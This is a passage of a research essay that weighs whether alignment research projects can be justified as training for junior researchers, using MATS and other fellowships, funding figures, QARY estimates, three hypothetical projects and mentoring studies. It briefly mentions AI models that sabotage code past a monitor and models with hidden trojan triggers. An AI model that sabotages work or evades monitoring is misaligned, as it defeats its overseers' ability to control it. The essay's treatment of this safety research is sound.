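# Research projects justified as training for future alignment researchers

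## Training projects in alignment research

Alignment research is research on making AI systems act as intended and without catastrophic harm. Some of it is theory, but much of it is experimental. Researchers deliberately train models to misbehave and study how the misbehaviour arises, look for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check, and examine models' internal workings to see how they produce their answers. The wider field, AI safety, also includes security, policy and governance, and is still small. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from a careers-advice nonprofit, counts a few dozen people working full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) splits the later figure into about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in everything else.

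A field growing at that rate needs new researchers, and it mostly trains them by giving them research to do. A junior person takes on a project, usually under someone more experienced, and finishes with some kind of result and, ideally, more ability. People who defend these projects often argue that although the paper may be minor, its author will do better work next time.

### Where juniors do projects

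The best-known setting for training projects is the fellowship, in which a junior researcher spends weeks or months on a project under a mentor. MATS, a nonprofit that works from Berkeley and London, has run one since late 2021. Pivotal Research (2026) runs a nine-week fellowship in London for about 25 people at a time. AI companies also run fellowships. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Each spends four months working towards a public output such as a paper.

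The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) admits both undergraduates and people with jobs. Its projects are remote, last three months and take 5 to 20 hours a week. The spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects. Kairos, which runs SPAR, counted 309 mentees on 80 projects in autumn 2025.

A doctorate is the slow route, requiring several years of research under a university supervisor. Charities sometimes provide extra funding for students working on safety topics. For example, the Cooperative AI Foundation gives its top-ranked 2026 doctoral fellows up to $40,000 a year towards living expenses for up to three years.

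Some people do projects outside any programme, on a grant for self-study. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* pays for independent study, unpaid internships, degrees and periods of "career exploration". Its examples of suitable applicants include a recent physics PhD who wants six months for a self-guided machine learning course and some side projects. A past recipient, Bryce Cai, planned to spend the grant period on introductory alignment projects but instead took an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and built a test of how well AI agents can design proteins. The internship led to a job. Cai estimates that the move into AI safety would have come several months later without the grant.

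These routes lead into one another. MATS suggests that applicants prepare with a SPAR project, a doctorate under a strong supervisor, or self-directed research. A junior researcher's first project is therefore often preparation for getting into the programme where they do their second.

### One fellow at MATS

The general application for the summer 2026 MATS cohort opened in mid-December, closed on 18 January and took an hour or two. A language model screened out people who clearly missed a minimum bar, and language models then graded the remaining applications against written rubrics. On the empirical track, which drew most of the applicants, research skills made up half of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. High scorers then applied to "streams", each a mentor or group of mentors with a shared agenda, and the mentors ranked the people they wanted, often after an interview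 or a work test. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 1,991 of the 2,203 applicants passed the first screen and 804 reached the streams. Mentors ranked 189 of them, and MATS made 126 offers, or 5.7% of applicants.

If lucky enough to be admitted, the physicist then had twelve weeks between June and August. MATS (2026) offered that cohort a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for compute (processor time for training and running models), a private room, meals and travel.

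Who picks the project depends on the stream. In autumn 2026, mentors in a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assigned the direction and left the tactics to the fellow. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group, mentor and fellow chose the project together, based on the group's research goals and the fellow's preferences. Anthropic's mentors pitched ideas at the start, and fellows had about a week to try some out before saying which they wanted.

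A mentor gives each MATS fellow at least an hour a week. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member whose job is to keep projects moving. Fellows spend the early weeks narrowing their question and learning what good progress looks like on work that nobody has assigned. They traditionally hand in a research plan about halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end.

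After the summer program, MATS fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work so far, and about three-quarters of fellows continue. MATS arranges $7,680 a month for their stipend and housing and another $8,000 a month for compute. A fellow who completes the extension has therefore worked for nine to fifteen months on what began as a summer project, most of that time with much less supervision.

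The terms have since become more generous. For the cohort that starts on 19 January 2027, MATS lists a stipend of $19,200 and $24,000 of compute, while MATS (2026) announced that technical fellows can use up to $16,000 of compute a month. Even at the lower compute figure, the stipend and compute total $43,200 per fellow, not counting housing, food, staff and the mentor's time.

### The scale of the effort

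Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have written about hiring, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. 80,000 Hours reports a similar estimate from Kairos and Constellation, another organisation that trains people for the field, of about 2,000 research fellows and about 300 fellows in other kinds of work. That is more than three new research graduates for each of the 600 technical full-time equivalents that McAleese gives for the field a year earlier. The comparison is rough, though no plausible correction would make the number small. The fellowship figures count people rather than years of full-time work, and someone who does two programmes in a year may be counted twice.

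Places are still scarce. Żurek finds that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Pivotal Research estimates that it accepts around 3% and that similar programmes accept 1 to 5%. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, relays an estimate of 3 to 10% for selective full-time programmes, closer to 20% for part-time remote ones, and 1.6% for Anthropic's. People can apply to several programmes at once, so their chance of getting into at least one is higher than their chance at any single programme.

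Philanthropy funds most of these projects. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work, and its "capacity building" team makes grants to bring more talented people into work on global catastrophic risks. Bergal, a member of that team, reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that it gave away over $150 million in 2025. Only part of that paid for research projects, since the team also funds university groups, careers advice and conferences. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving's spending across its AI work, which covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects to spend over $1 billion in 2026.

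Some funders think training already gets enough attention. When EA Funds launched its Transformative AI Fund in 2026, it wrote that the field has "a lot of machinery for finding and developing people" and much less for starting organisations. Senior researchers who can supervise junior ones are also scarce.

### What a project can yield

The obvious product of these training projects is research findings. MATS counts more than 215 research publications in four years, and over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship.

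The other products are abilities the researcher keeps. One is technical skill, which includes writing training code, running experiments that do not fail unnoticed, and reading the results correctly. Another is research judgment, often called "research taste", which is the ability to choose promising questions, scope them and know when to stop. Fellows seem to distinguish the two. MATS asked fellows in its winter 2023–24 cohort to rate their own improvement on ten-point scales, and the average gain was 1.53 points for depth of technical skill, 1.35 for research taste and 1.93 for breadth of knowledge, the largest gain. Self-ratings are weak evidence of how much anyone learned.

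Then there are contacts. The median fellow in the same cohort made five professional connections and found five potential collaborators.

A project can also supply a credential, meaning evidence of ability that an employer can see, such as a paper or a reference. Programmes differ in how openly they offer this. SPAR tells applicants that the work they produce will be a strong signal for future opportunities. MATS advises people to reconsider if they mainly want "an academic credential or resume signal", though its alumni seem to get one anyway. In a 2025 survey, MATS asked its alumni how the programme had helped them. Of the 123 who replied, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Successful alumni were probably more likely to reply, so the totals are weak evidence about fellows in general, but respondents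 named a stronger résumé almost as often as skill.

Finally, people learn from a project whether research suits them, and which kind. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave Bergal an account of a year of internships after university. Nanda described the first, in theoretical research, as "kind of useless impact wise". Nanda also rates the second, empirical work at DeepMind, as not very impactful, but it taught real skills and made the career feel achievable. The third was remote, across an eight-hour time difference, and a poor fit. Nanda then took a job at Anthropic, found a suitable line of research, and stayed in the field. The account shows that a project with little research value can still matter a good deal to the person who did it, but Bergal acknowledges having chosen the testimonials, and they leave out people for whom such a year led nowhere.

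A project's direct output is the value of its findings, regardless of who produced them. Its training value is the additional work its participants can later do because of the project, compared with what they would have done without it. This counterfactual is easy to forget. If a physicist learns a lot during a summer at MATS but would have learned the same things in a doctorate that was available anyway, the summer has little training value.

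### Three projects

Three invented projects, all within reach of a capable junior, make the choice more concrete.

In project A, a junior researcher replicates a published safety result using a different family of freely available models. Anthropic's fellows discovered the effect, called subliminal learning. When a "teacher" model with a preference for owls writes out sequences of numbers, a "student" model trained on those numbers develops the same preference. This happens only when both models started from the same base model. The effect will most likely appear again, which would slightly increase confidence in a result people already believed. If it doesn't appear, the failure is new information, provided the researcher hasn't made a mistake.

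Project B is an interpretability study of a very small model. Interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a model compute what. Anthropic says its own interpretability work aims to understand language models well enough to allow "more targeted interventions and safety measures". The model in project B is very different from a language model and will never be deployed. It is a network that has learned to add hours on a clock face, so that nine plus five makes two, and the researcher works out, weight by weight, the procedure it uses. Real fellows do similar work. MATS lists *A Toy Model of Universality* among the projects from its summer 2022 cohort. That paper studies how networks learn group operations, the family of mathematical rules that includes clock arithmetic.

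Project C tries to answer an open question for a safety team at an AI company. The team uses one model to monitor another as it writes code, and needs to know whether the monitor misses more sabotage when a job runs for many hours. The team will change its set-up according to the answer and does not care who finds it. Anthropic's programme works in a similar way, with mentors pitching questions from the company's own research priorities.

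Project C hardly needs to be justified as training, because somebody wants the result. Project B badly needs that justification unless its findings carry over to larger models, and project A falls somewhere in between. A mentor might still steer a newcomer to A or B, reasoning that a beginner will finish it, can check the answer and will be more useful to the safety team a year later. That choice takes months of the newcomer's work, hours the mentor could have spent on their own research, and money the funder could have used to hire somebody who already knows how to do project C. When is a funder, a mentor or a student justified in choosing a project mainly to train the researcher?

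## The argument for valuing a project by the researcher it trains

Suppose a mentor steers a newcomer to project B, which studies the tiny network that adds hours on a clock face, knowing the findings will hardly matter. The newcomer will learn a lot, but that makes B the right choice only if six things are true.

1. The project improves the person who does it. Otherwise only the findings count, and B's findings are worth very little.
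2. The improvement would not have come anyway. Otherwise the project has no training value, however much the newcomer learns.
3. The person goes on to important work. Someone who learns to run careful experiments and then takes a job in finance keeps the skill, but alignment research gets nothing from it.
4. Nobody else would have done that later work as well. If an equally good runner-up would have taken the post, the training has mostly changed who holds it. This is called displacement.
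5. The gain is bigger than the cost in the mentor's and the trainee's time. Otherwise the newcomer improves and the field still ends up with less research.
6. No available project would train this person as well and yield better findings. If there is one, they should do that instead.

Premises 1 to 5 could all hold for project B and still show only that the newcomer should do some project with this mentor. Choosing B in particular requires premise 6, which is a substitution test of whether the best alternative the same person could realistically do under the same mentor would train them as well. If it would, and it has better findings, then training was not a reason to do B. The test is easy to skip because people can see what the newcomer learned from B but not what they would have learned from another project.

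### The multiplier argument

Funders and careers advisers usually make this argument about people rather than projects. 80,000 Hours' *Building effective altruism*, a guide to promoting the movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, gives the simplest version. Someone who promises a tenth of their income to effective charities, and then talks a friend into making the same promise, does roughly double the good they would have done alone. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* applies this "multiplier effect" to careers. If you spend a little time bringing an equally talented friend into the field for the rest of their career, you nearly double your impact.

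Bergal calls this the naive case, and writes that whether it works depends on how good your own direct work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people as talented as you. The post's evidence is about persuasion. In 2023 Bergal's team asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four biggest influences on their careers. Without prompting, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team funded. Bergal warns that the team found some respondents through those same programmes, and that they knew which funder was asking.

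Bergal admitted to having no rigorous way to compare the value of direct work with that of field-building, but intuitively thought that many recent hires at research organisations could do more good by building up the field. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, was less sure how many of them have the ability to do that. Shlegeris thought MATS was "at the very least competitive" with Redwood as a way of getting safety research done, and found it very unclear which approach was better.

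Even if Bergal is right, the argument supports recruitment much better than training projects. The influences people named most often were university groups (25%) and 80,000 Hours (20%). Only 2% named MATS, but it was still new and few of them could have attended it, so the low figure is not evidence against fellowships. The 60% is hardly evidence for them, though. Persuading someone to enter the field also adds a whole career, whereas project B adds some skill to a career the newcomer may already have chosen.

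The arithmetic also depends on who gets the credit. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of the 7,000 students in BlueDot Impact's AI safety courses have taken full-time jobs in the field. It reasons that if the courses made each of them only 10% more likely to do so, that is equivalent to nearly 100 careers, but nobody measured the 10%. Nearly 1,000 people is also close to the size of the whole field as 80,000 Hours counted it in 2025, so other programmes are probably counting many of the same people.

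Shah (2016), in *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"*, described this problem in effective altruism. In his example, five organisations each spend $1,000 on Alice, who then does an extra $2,000 worth of good. Each organisation may be right that Alice would not have done it without them, and each can report a return of two to one, but together they have spent $5,000 to get $2,000 worth of good. The same could easily happen with a junior researcher who takes a BlueDot course, does a SPAR project and then goes to MATS.

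Shah also pointed out that published multipliers are averages, and that the next dollar probably achieves less. For a fellowship, that dollar pays for the last person admitted, who may gain less than the typical alumnus. When Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours objected, Shah conceded that economies of scale could matter more than diminishing returns. That point was about small organisations, and economies of scale are less likely to outweigh diminishing returns in a field that trains 2,000 fellows a year and is short of people to supervise them.

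Readers of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* mostly disputed that trainees go on to important work. One worried that they end up making AI more capable. Another answered with invented numbers: if there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each side, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. That helps only if the ratio is what matters. If extra capabilities researchers bring dangerous systems closer, adding 500 of them does harm whatever happens to the ratio. A commenter from MATS reported that its alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job, and guessed that one new safety researcher makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, or perhaps 10. On either guess the good outweighs the harm, but the commenter does not explain where the guesses come from.

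A harsher objection was that recruiting people to work on extinction risk led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so may have done more harm than good. The reply was that anyone who counts harms that broadly has to count benefits just as broadly, including a community that took the risks seriously early on, but neither side had a way to weigh the harms against the benefits.

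Another commenter expected about half of next year's newcomers never to catch up with AI systems at research. One response was that very little of the field's impact comes from its research. That may still justify recruiting people, but it weakens the case for training projects, because becoming 10% better at research matters little if research has so little impact.

Most people who make the multiplier argument run or fund the programmes it favours. The post *AI safety undervalues founders* credits field-builders with "multiplier effects" and discloses its author's conflict of interest.

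### Quality-adjusted research years

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, commissioned an earlier attempt to put training and direct research on one scale. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning who is at their peak and working on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop deliberately misleading inputs from fooling a model. The model estimates each participant's contribution over 60 years:

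QARYs = s × a × ∫ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) q(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = 60

Here *s* is the weight for the type of researcher and *a* is ability. The integral includes the hours worked, the relevance of the topic, productivity relative to the person's peak, a discount for delay, and the probability that the person is still in AI. The modellers calculate this with and without the programme, and take the difference as the benefit.

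In a simple example with no discounting, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would otherwise have worked on topics with no relevance to safety. Those who become research scientists would start in two years and work until year 60, so the expected gain per student is 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. The ten students together add an expected 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

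The full model counts an hour of a doctoral student's research as a tenth of a scientist's, and discounts research by 20% for each year of delay. Under that discount, one year of research today is worth about six years of research that starts eight years from now. Whether training came out ahead of direct research depended on the programme. Stipends for undergraduates to do safety research, the programme most like the projects in question here, came out at 340 QARYs per million dollars. That is twice the 170 for paying an exceptionally able scientist to spend a year on trojans (hidden triggers that make an AI model misbehave). A summer course for undergraduates came out at 19, about a ninth of the scientist's figure.

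I would not put much weight on the factor of two. Before the modellers allowed for delay, attrition and changes in productivity, the stipends scored 18,000, so those adjustments reduced the estimate about fiftyfold. Reasonable disagreement about the relevance of research topics could also change the result a thousandfold. The modellers describe most of their inputs as second-hand guesses made after a moment's thought.

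A calculation in the discussion of *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which evaluates another research programme for newcomers, gives 333 QARYs per million dollars. The match with the figure for stipends is a coincidence. The calculation assumes that each new researcher costs $30,000 and goes on to do ten quality-adjusted years of work. The second assumption covers most of what an evaluation would need to find out.

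The model also treats ability as fixed. In the model, a programme can change whether someone becomes a researcher and what they work on, but it cannot make them better at research, which is the main benefit people claim for project B. The formula also omits displacement, since it has no term for whoever would otherwise have taken the job.

### A sum for one project

Estimating the training value of a single project takes fewer inputs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a project makes a junior researcher 10% better at research, and that this person has eight working years left and an 80% chance of staying in the field. The gain is 0.10 × 8 × 0.8 = 0.64 researcher-years, or nearly eight months of extra work.

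If 70% of the improvement would have come anyway, from a job, a doctorate or another fellowship, the project adds 0.19 researcher-years. The mentor also spends 20 hours on the project. If an hour of the mentor's time is worth five of the junior's, that is 100 junior hours, or 0.05 of a 2,000-hour year. The net gain is about 0.14 researcher-years, or seven weeks.

Seven weeks is less than the twelve full-time weeks (0.24 researcher-years) the project takes, so if the newcomer could have spent the summer on useful alignment research, a project that only trains them is a loss. It breaks even if about 45% of the improvement is extra, rather than 30%. If the newcomer would otherwise have been outside the field, alignment research loses nothing, but whatever they would have been doing still loses their time. One reader of Bergal's post complained that the field ignores this loss, and asked why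 somebody with a decade of experience feeding the homeless should move to AI safety.

The sum leaves out displacement, which would lower the result, and any effect the project has on whether the person stays. Raising the chance of staying by ten percentage points would be worth 0.10 × 8 = 0.8 researcher-years, more than four times the 0.19 from skill. On these numbers, keeping somebody in the field matters much more than making them better at research, which explains much of the multiplier argument's appeal. But this gives little support to project B in particular, because a newcomer may be just as likely to stay after doing project C, and perhaps more likely if a safety team uses their answer.

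### Which project wins

Comparing the three projects requires a value for their findings. Suppose the safety team in project C would otherwise spend ten weeks of junior time (0.2 researcher-years) getting its answer, and a newcomer has an even chance of getting it for them. C's findings are then worth 0.10 researcher-years. We can assume 0.05 for project A, the replication, and 0.01 for project B. Suppose also that the mentor is right that B teaches beginners the most because it is easy to finish and check, while C may leave the newcomer stuck and takes twice as much of the mentor's time.

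| | A: replication | B: small model | C: monitoring question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of findings | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Improvement in skill | 10% | 15% | 8% |
| Training value | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Mentor's time | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Net, in researcher-years | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

B ranks first, then A, then C. The table leaves out the trainee's own time because it is the same for all three projects and cannot change their order, but it can change whether any of them is worth doing. If the trainee had useful research to do instead, subtracting 0.24 for that time would leave B at about zero and A and C below zero.

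B's lead over C depends mostly on how much more it teaches. With the other inputs unchanged, B stays ahead only if it improves the newcomer by about two percentage points more than C does. If all three projects improve the newcomer by 10%, A and C tie at 0.19 and B comes last. No mentor can measure a difference of two points, so a mentor who prefers B is relying on a hunch about how beginners learn.

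The hunch may be wrong. A commenter on Shah's post argued that a community might learn more from working directly on problems than from building itself up, because direct work could give it better feedback and deeper knowledge of an area. The comment was about effective altruism as a whole, but the same could be true of a newcomer. A safety team will tell a newcomer on project C whether their answer was useful, but they may get no such feedback on project B.

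C's findings could also be worth more. If the newcomer were certain to answer the question, C would be worth as much as B. If the answer were worth a full researcher-year to the safety team, perhaps because the team is about to rely on the monitor, C would be worth 0.55, well above B, even with a 50% chance of success.

The share of the newcomer's improvement that would have happened anyway does not much affect the order of the projects. B stays ahead of C until that share exceeds about 90%. But the share changes the totals a lot, and if the newcomer would have learned everything anyway, the totals for A and C are zero and B's is slightly negative. The number of working years has a similar effect, since it multiplies the training value of all three projects.

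### Bonus, tie-breaker or main reason

"It's good training" can mean at least three things, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

Justifying a project as training can mean that the training is a bonus. The safety team wants the findings from project C, and a junior can produce them and will also learn something. The findings alone justify the project, so it would be worth doing even if the junior learned nothing. 80,000 Hours has this in mind when it notes that an academic can spend most of their time on research and still train dozens of students.

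Training value can also break a tie between projects. Suppose a mentor can offer a newcomer two replications that are about equally useful, and picks the one that will teach the newcomer to write training code. The mentor has to be right about which project teaches more, but does not need to know how much the teaching is worth or whether the newcomer will still be in the field in eight years.

Training can also be the main reason for a project, as it has to be for project B. The findings would then not justify the time and money, so the case for the project depends on all six premises. A defense that treats training as the main reason is inadequate if it offers only evidence that would be enough for a bonus, such as that the fellow enjoyed the project, learned a lot and got a job. All of that could be true even if the fellow should have done project C instead.

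### Telling people what the project is for

Choosing a project mainly for its training value is not dishonest in itself. Students routinely do exercises whose answers nobody else needs. It is different when a mentor picks a project to train a newcomer but tells everyone that its findings matter, because the people involved might not have agreed if they had known the real reason.

Overstating a project's importance harms the trainee most. Somebody who believes that project B will help make language models safer may turn down a project that would. A mentor who presents a minor question as an important one also damages the trainee's research judgment, which makes the project less useful as training, the reason for doing it.

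On the other hand, people may work harder when they think the answer matters, and a newcomer who hears that nobody needs the result may not bother to check it. But the mentor can truthfully say that the question is real, that the answer will probably be of minor interest, and that the project is a good one to start with because mistakes will be easy to see. For many beginners, that would be motivation enough. If a newcomer would refuse the project after hearing this, the mentor should not get them to agree by describing it differently.

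The alternatives a funder should compare a project with depend on its stated purpose. If the grant is for findings, the alternative is hiring somebody experienced to do project C, but if it is for training, the alternatives are other ways of training people. In that case, the funder should also ask what the trainee would have done otherwise and where past trainees have ended up. An applicant who promises findings and later justifies the project as training avoids both comparisons.

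Readers of the paper don't have to know why the mentor chose the topic, as long as the paper is accurate and does not exaggerate what its results imply for larger models. If it does exaggerate, other researchers may waste months building on it, and that lost time should count against the project's value.

Medicine has some experience of being open about this. In *A quantitative cross-sectional study assessing the surgical trainee perception*, a survey about learning in the operating room, researchers told participants that the work was for an educational award. Such openness also lets people ask whether a project educates. The UK's Health Research Authority receives hundreds of applications a year for projects that students do as part of their courses. In 2019 it reviewed these projects with universities and students and, according to its *Student research*, heard that some gave students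 no experience of how people do modern health research. It responded with plans to restrict the kinds of research that certain students could do in the National Health Service.

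## How researchers acquire skill and judgment

The comparison of the three projects assumed that project B, the small network, teaches a newcomer more than project C, the monitoring question. Whether it does depends on what a beginner has to learn and how quickly they discover their mistakes. A beginner can practise running experiments several times a day but may choose a research question only a few times a year.

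### Running experiments

In the first week of project B, the newcomer trains the network on clock sums and checks its answers, which takes minutes. Clock sums have definite answers, so the newcomer can be sure when the network gets one wrong. They then guess which part of the network computes the sums, switch it off and see whether the answers go wrong. If the answers are still right, the guess was probably mistaken, and the newcomer can try another the same morning. A twelve-week project has time for hundreds of these attempts.

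Project A, the replication, offers something similar if the newcomer starts by reproducing the published result on the original models, because they can check their results against the paper. Once they switch to a new family of models, they can no longer do this, and a failure to reproduce the result could be a discovery or a bug.

Practice corrects only the mistakes that researchers notice, and some mistakes produce no error message. For example, different language models need prompts in different formats, and the wrong format may make a model perform only slightly worse, so the results look plausible but are wrong. Beginners may also compare a new method with a weak baseline, or study the averages without reading the model's outputs.

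In *How I think about my research process*, Nanda writes that the best way to learn to direct research is to try things, make predictions and check which were right. Nanda advises newcomers to interpretability to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, they should work in sprints of one or two weeks and drop any project that isn't going very well. Learning to come up with good ideas takes much longer, so they can borrow their early ones, for instance by extending a published paper. This advice suits interpretability, where experiments on small models take little time and compute. A newcomer on project C, where each experiment runs for many hours, will get far fewer attempts.

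### Why judgment takes longer

Besides choosing questions, researchers have to decide which odd results to follow up and which experiment would settle an argument. They can find out quickly whether some of these decisions were good. If an experiment meant to separate two explanations gives results that fit both, the researcher knows within days that the design was poor. Finding out whether the project was worth starting takes much longer. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah points out in *Research Taste Exercises*, a set of rough notes, that testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year.

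Each piece of feedback is also noisy. A good question can fail because of a bug, and a poor one can produce a publishable result. Suppose a researcher finishes four projects a year and wants to know how often their choices work out. After one year, the margin of error on their success rate is roughly 50 percentage points, so they have learned almost nothing. Reducing the margin to 20 points takes about 24 projects, or six years. One-week sprints would produce 24 results in under six months, but a week can usually show only that a question is workable, not that anyone needs the answer.

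This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts each project only as a pass or a fail. A newcomer who writes down in advance why they expect a project to work can later see, if it fails, which assumption was wrong, such as that the effect would be large enough to measure or that nobody had already answered the question. This is a good reason to make predictions, as Nanda recommends, though the recommendation is based on experience of research and mentoring rather than a trial.

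Another difficulty is that much alignment research concerns AI systems that do not exist yet. A method for supervising very capable systems could look promising for years and then fail on the first system that needs it. Until then, researchers have to rely on each other's opinions about whether the question was a good one. Project C mostly avoids this problem because the safety team will either change its monitor or leave it alone.

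A newcomer can get faster feedback by predicting a mentor's judgment. Before asking the mentor which of two experiments to run, they guess the answer and the reasons for it, then compare. They get an answer in minutes and can repeat the exercise every week. However, the exercise teaches them to predict the mentor, so if the mentor favours an approach that won't work, the newcomer learns to favour it too. In alignment, it may be years before either of them finds out.

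A good mentor also has to hold back sometimes. Pointing out every dead end saves the newcomer days of work, but then the newcomer doesn't get to practice noticing them.

### Tacit knowledge

Mentors have some tacit knowledge, which they can use but have trouble putting into words. A mentor may glance at a graph, say that the curve looks too clean, and only afterwards work out why. A newcomer who sees this often enough starts to distrust clean curves. They would not learn this from published papers, which mostly leave out failed attempts and the reasons for abandoning them.

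Brian Uzzi, who studies scientific careers at Northwestern University, has argued in Kellogg Insight, the magazine of Northwestern's business school, that mentors pass on tacit knowledge best face to face. Uzzi worried that remote work during the pandemic would hurt junior researchers. If Uzzi is right about face-to-face mentoring, a remote SPAR project of a few hours a week teaches less tacit knowledge than a summer in an office with a mentor. But Uzzi's research used records of who supervised whom and what they published, and these records cannot show whether people worked in the same room.

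### Whether the mentor makes a difference

Successful scientists often trained under other successful scientists. This is weak evidence that the training made them successful, because eminent mentors can choose their students and able students their mentors. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed American Nobel laureates and, according to *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships*, found that most had been quite selective about their academic mentor. Many had worked under another laureate, generally before either of them won the prize, and a student who can recognise a future laureate already has unusually good judgment.

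Researchers who want to measure what mentors add need students to end up with better or worse mentors for reasons unrelated to talent. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) uses such a case from Nazi Germany. In 1933 and 1934 the government expelled 18% of the country's mathematics professors, the great majority of them Jewish or of Jewish descent. Göttingen lost ten of its seventeen, while many departments lost none. Waldinger followed 690 people who took doctorates between 1923 and 1938, and compared the change in students' outcomes in departments that lost professors with the change elsewhere.

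The study measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors. An improvement of one standard deviation raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, against an average of 24%, and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points, against an average of 19%. Upheaval alone is unlikely to explain this. Some departments, such as the one at Aachen, lost several professors but ended up with a higher citation average, because those who left had fewer citations than those who stayed.

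Waldinger's measure covers a whole department, so it does not isolate the supervisor's effect. Students who lost an eminent professor also lost that person's lectures, introductions and references.

Kikuchi and Nakajima (2017), in *Evaluating Professor Value-added*, came closer to measuring an individual mentor's effect. They studied a leading Japanese physics programme in which students usually stayed on under a new adviser if their old one retired, moved or died. If advisers differ in quality, some students who switch get a better one and others a worse one, so growth in research output between the master's degree and the doctorate should vary more among students who switched than among those who didn't. It did, and from the extra variation they estimated that an adviser who is one standard deviation better adds 0.64 first-author papers in top journals during a doctorate.

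They still found a strong effect when they counted only moves and deaths, which students could hardly have foreseen. The effect also stayed strong when they gave students no credit for papers written with their adviser, so the better advisers were not simply adding students' names to their own work. On average, switching neither helped nor harmed students. The method shows that some advisers add much more than others, but not what those advisers do differently.

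In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) used far more data, covering 37,157 scientists, but controlled less well for selection. They put mentors into groups of six with similar records on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. That mentor's students who graduated before the prize were 2.1 times as likely to win prizes themselves as students of the other five, after adjusting for other differences.

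For about ten years after graduating, the students of future prizewinners received fewer citations than the comparison group, 28 a year against 37, which makes it less likely that they were stronger students from the start. But matching can only account for recorded differences. Zuckerman's laureates chose their mentors carefully, and a student may be able to tell which of two equally cited mentors has better ideas. Prizewinners are also well placed to recommend their former students for prizes.

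In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) found that postdoctoral mentors mattered more than doctoral supervisors to the success of 18,856 biomedical researchers. The same problem affects this result, because by the time somebody applies for a postdoctoral job, both sides know much more about whom they are choosing.

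Random assignment is the cleanest way to deal with selection, and the American Economic Association used it for a series of two-day workshops for women in junior academic posts. The organisers had more applicants than places and chose participants at random within each research area. Small groups met one or two senior economists and spent about an hour on each participant's paper, and panels covered publishing, grants and tenure. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) followed 365 applicants for four to fourteen years. The workshop led to about 1.6 more papers before tenure, against an average of 7.3, and raised the chance of tenure at one of the world's top 50 departments by 9 percentage points. It had no clear effect on the overall chance of getting tenure, because participants were less likely to have tenure at unranked institutions.

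The first results had looked better. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010) reported three additional publications after five years for women who attended the 2004 workshop. The two counts cover different periods, so they are not strictly comparable, but anyone who judged the programme by its first cohort would have expected too much.

The women in the trial already had doctorates, and two days is little time to become a better researcher. Ginther and colleagues suggest that role models, networks and advice about how the system works may explain part of the effect on tenure. The trial is therefore good evidence that contact with senior people can change a career, but much weaker evidence that it improves research skill.

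### What MATS recorded in 2023–24

Unusually detailed records exist for the MATS cohort of winter 2023–24, which had 63 fellows and a ten-week research phase. Fellows' self-ratings rose less for research taste (how well they could independently revise the direction of their research) than for technical skill. One would expect this if judgment is slow to learn, but the gap was only 0.18 points. Some fellows rated themselves lower on some scales at the end of the programme than at the start, possibly because they had learned how much they didn't know.

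Mentors also rated the fellows, on average, 7.4 for technical skill and 7.2 for taste. They did this only once, halfway through, so their ratings cannot show growth. They thought 43 of the 56 fellows they assessed could probably publish a first-author paper at a top conference within a year if they wanted to. That is encouraging, but the mentors had picked these fellows from a large pool of applicants, and many might have been able to do this without MATS.

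The fellows gave the programme an average score of 9.2 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend it, but satisfaction is easy to produce. The National Academies' *The Science of Effective Mentorship in STEMM* (2019), a review of mentoring in science and medicine, concludes that attitudes change faster than any other outcome of mentoring. It also found that most of the 35 instruments for assessing mentoring relationships in higher education record the trainee's view. A better test of research judgment would be to give fellows several project proposals before and after the programme, ask them to predict which would work, and check their predictions once the outcomes are known.

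### Which features of a project matter

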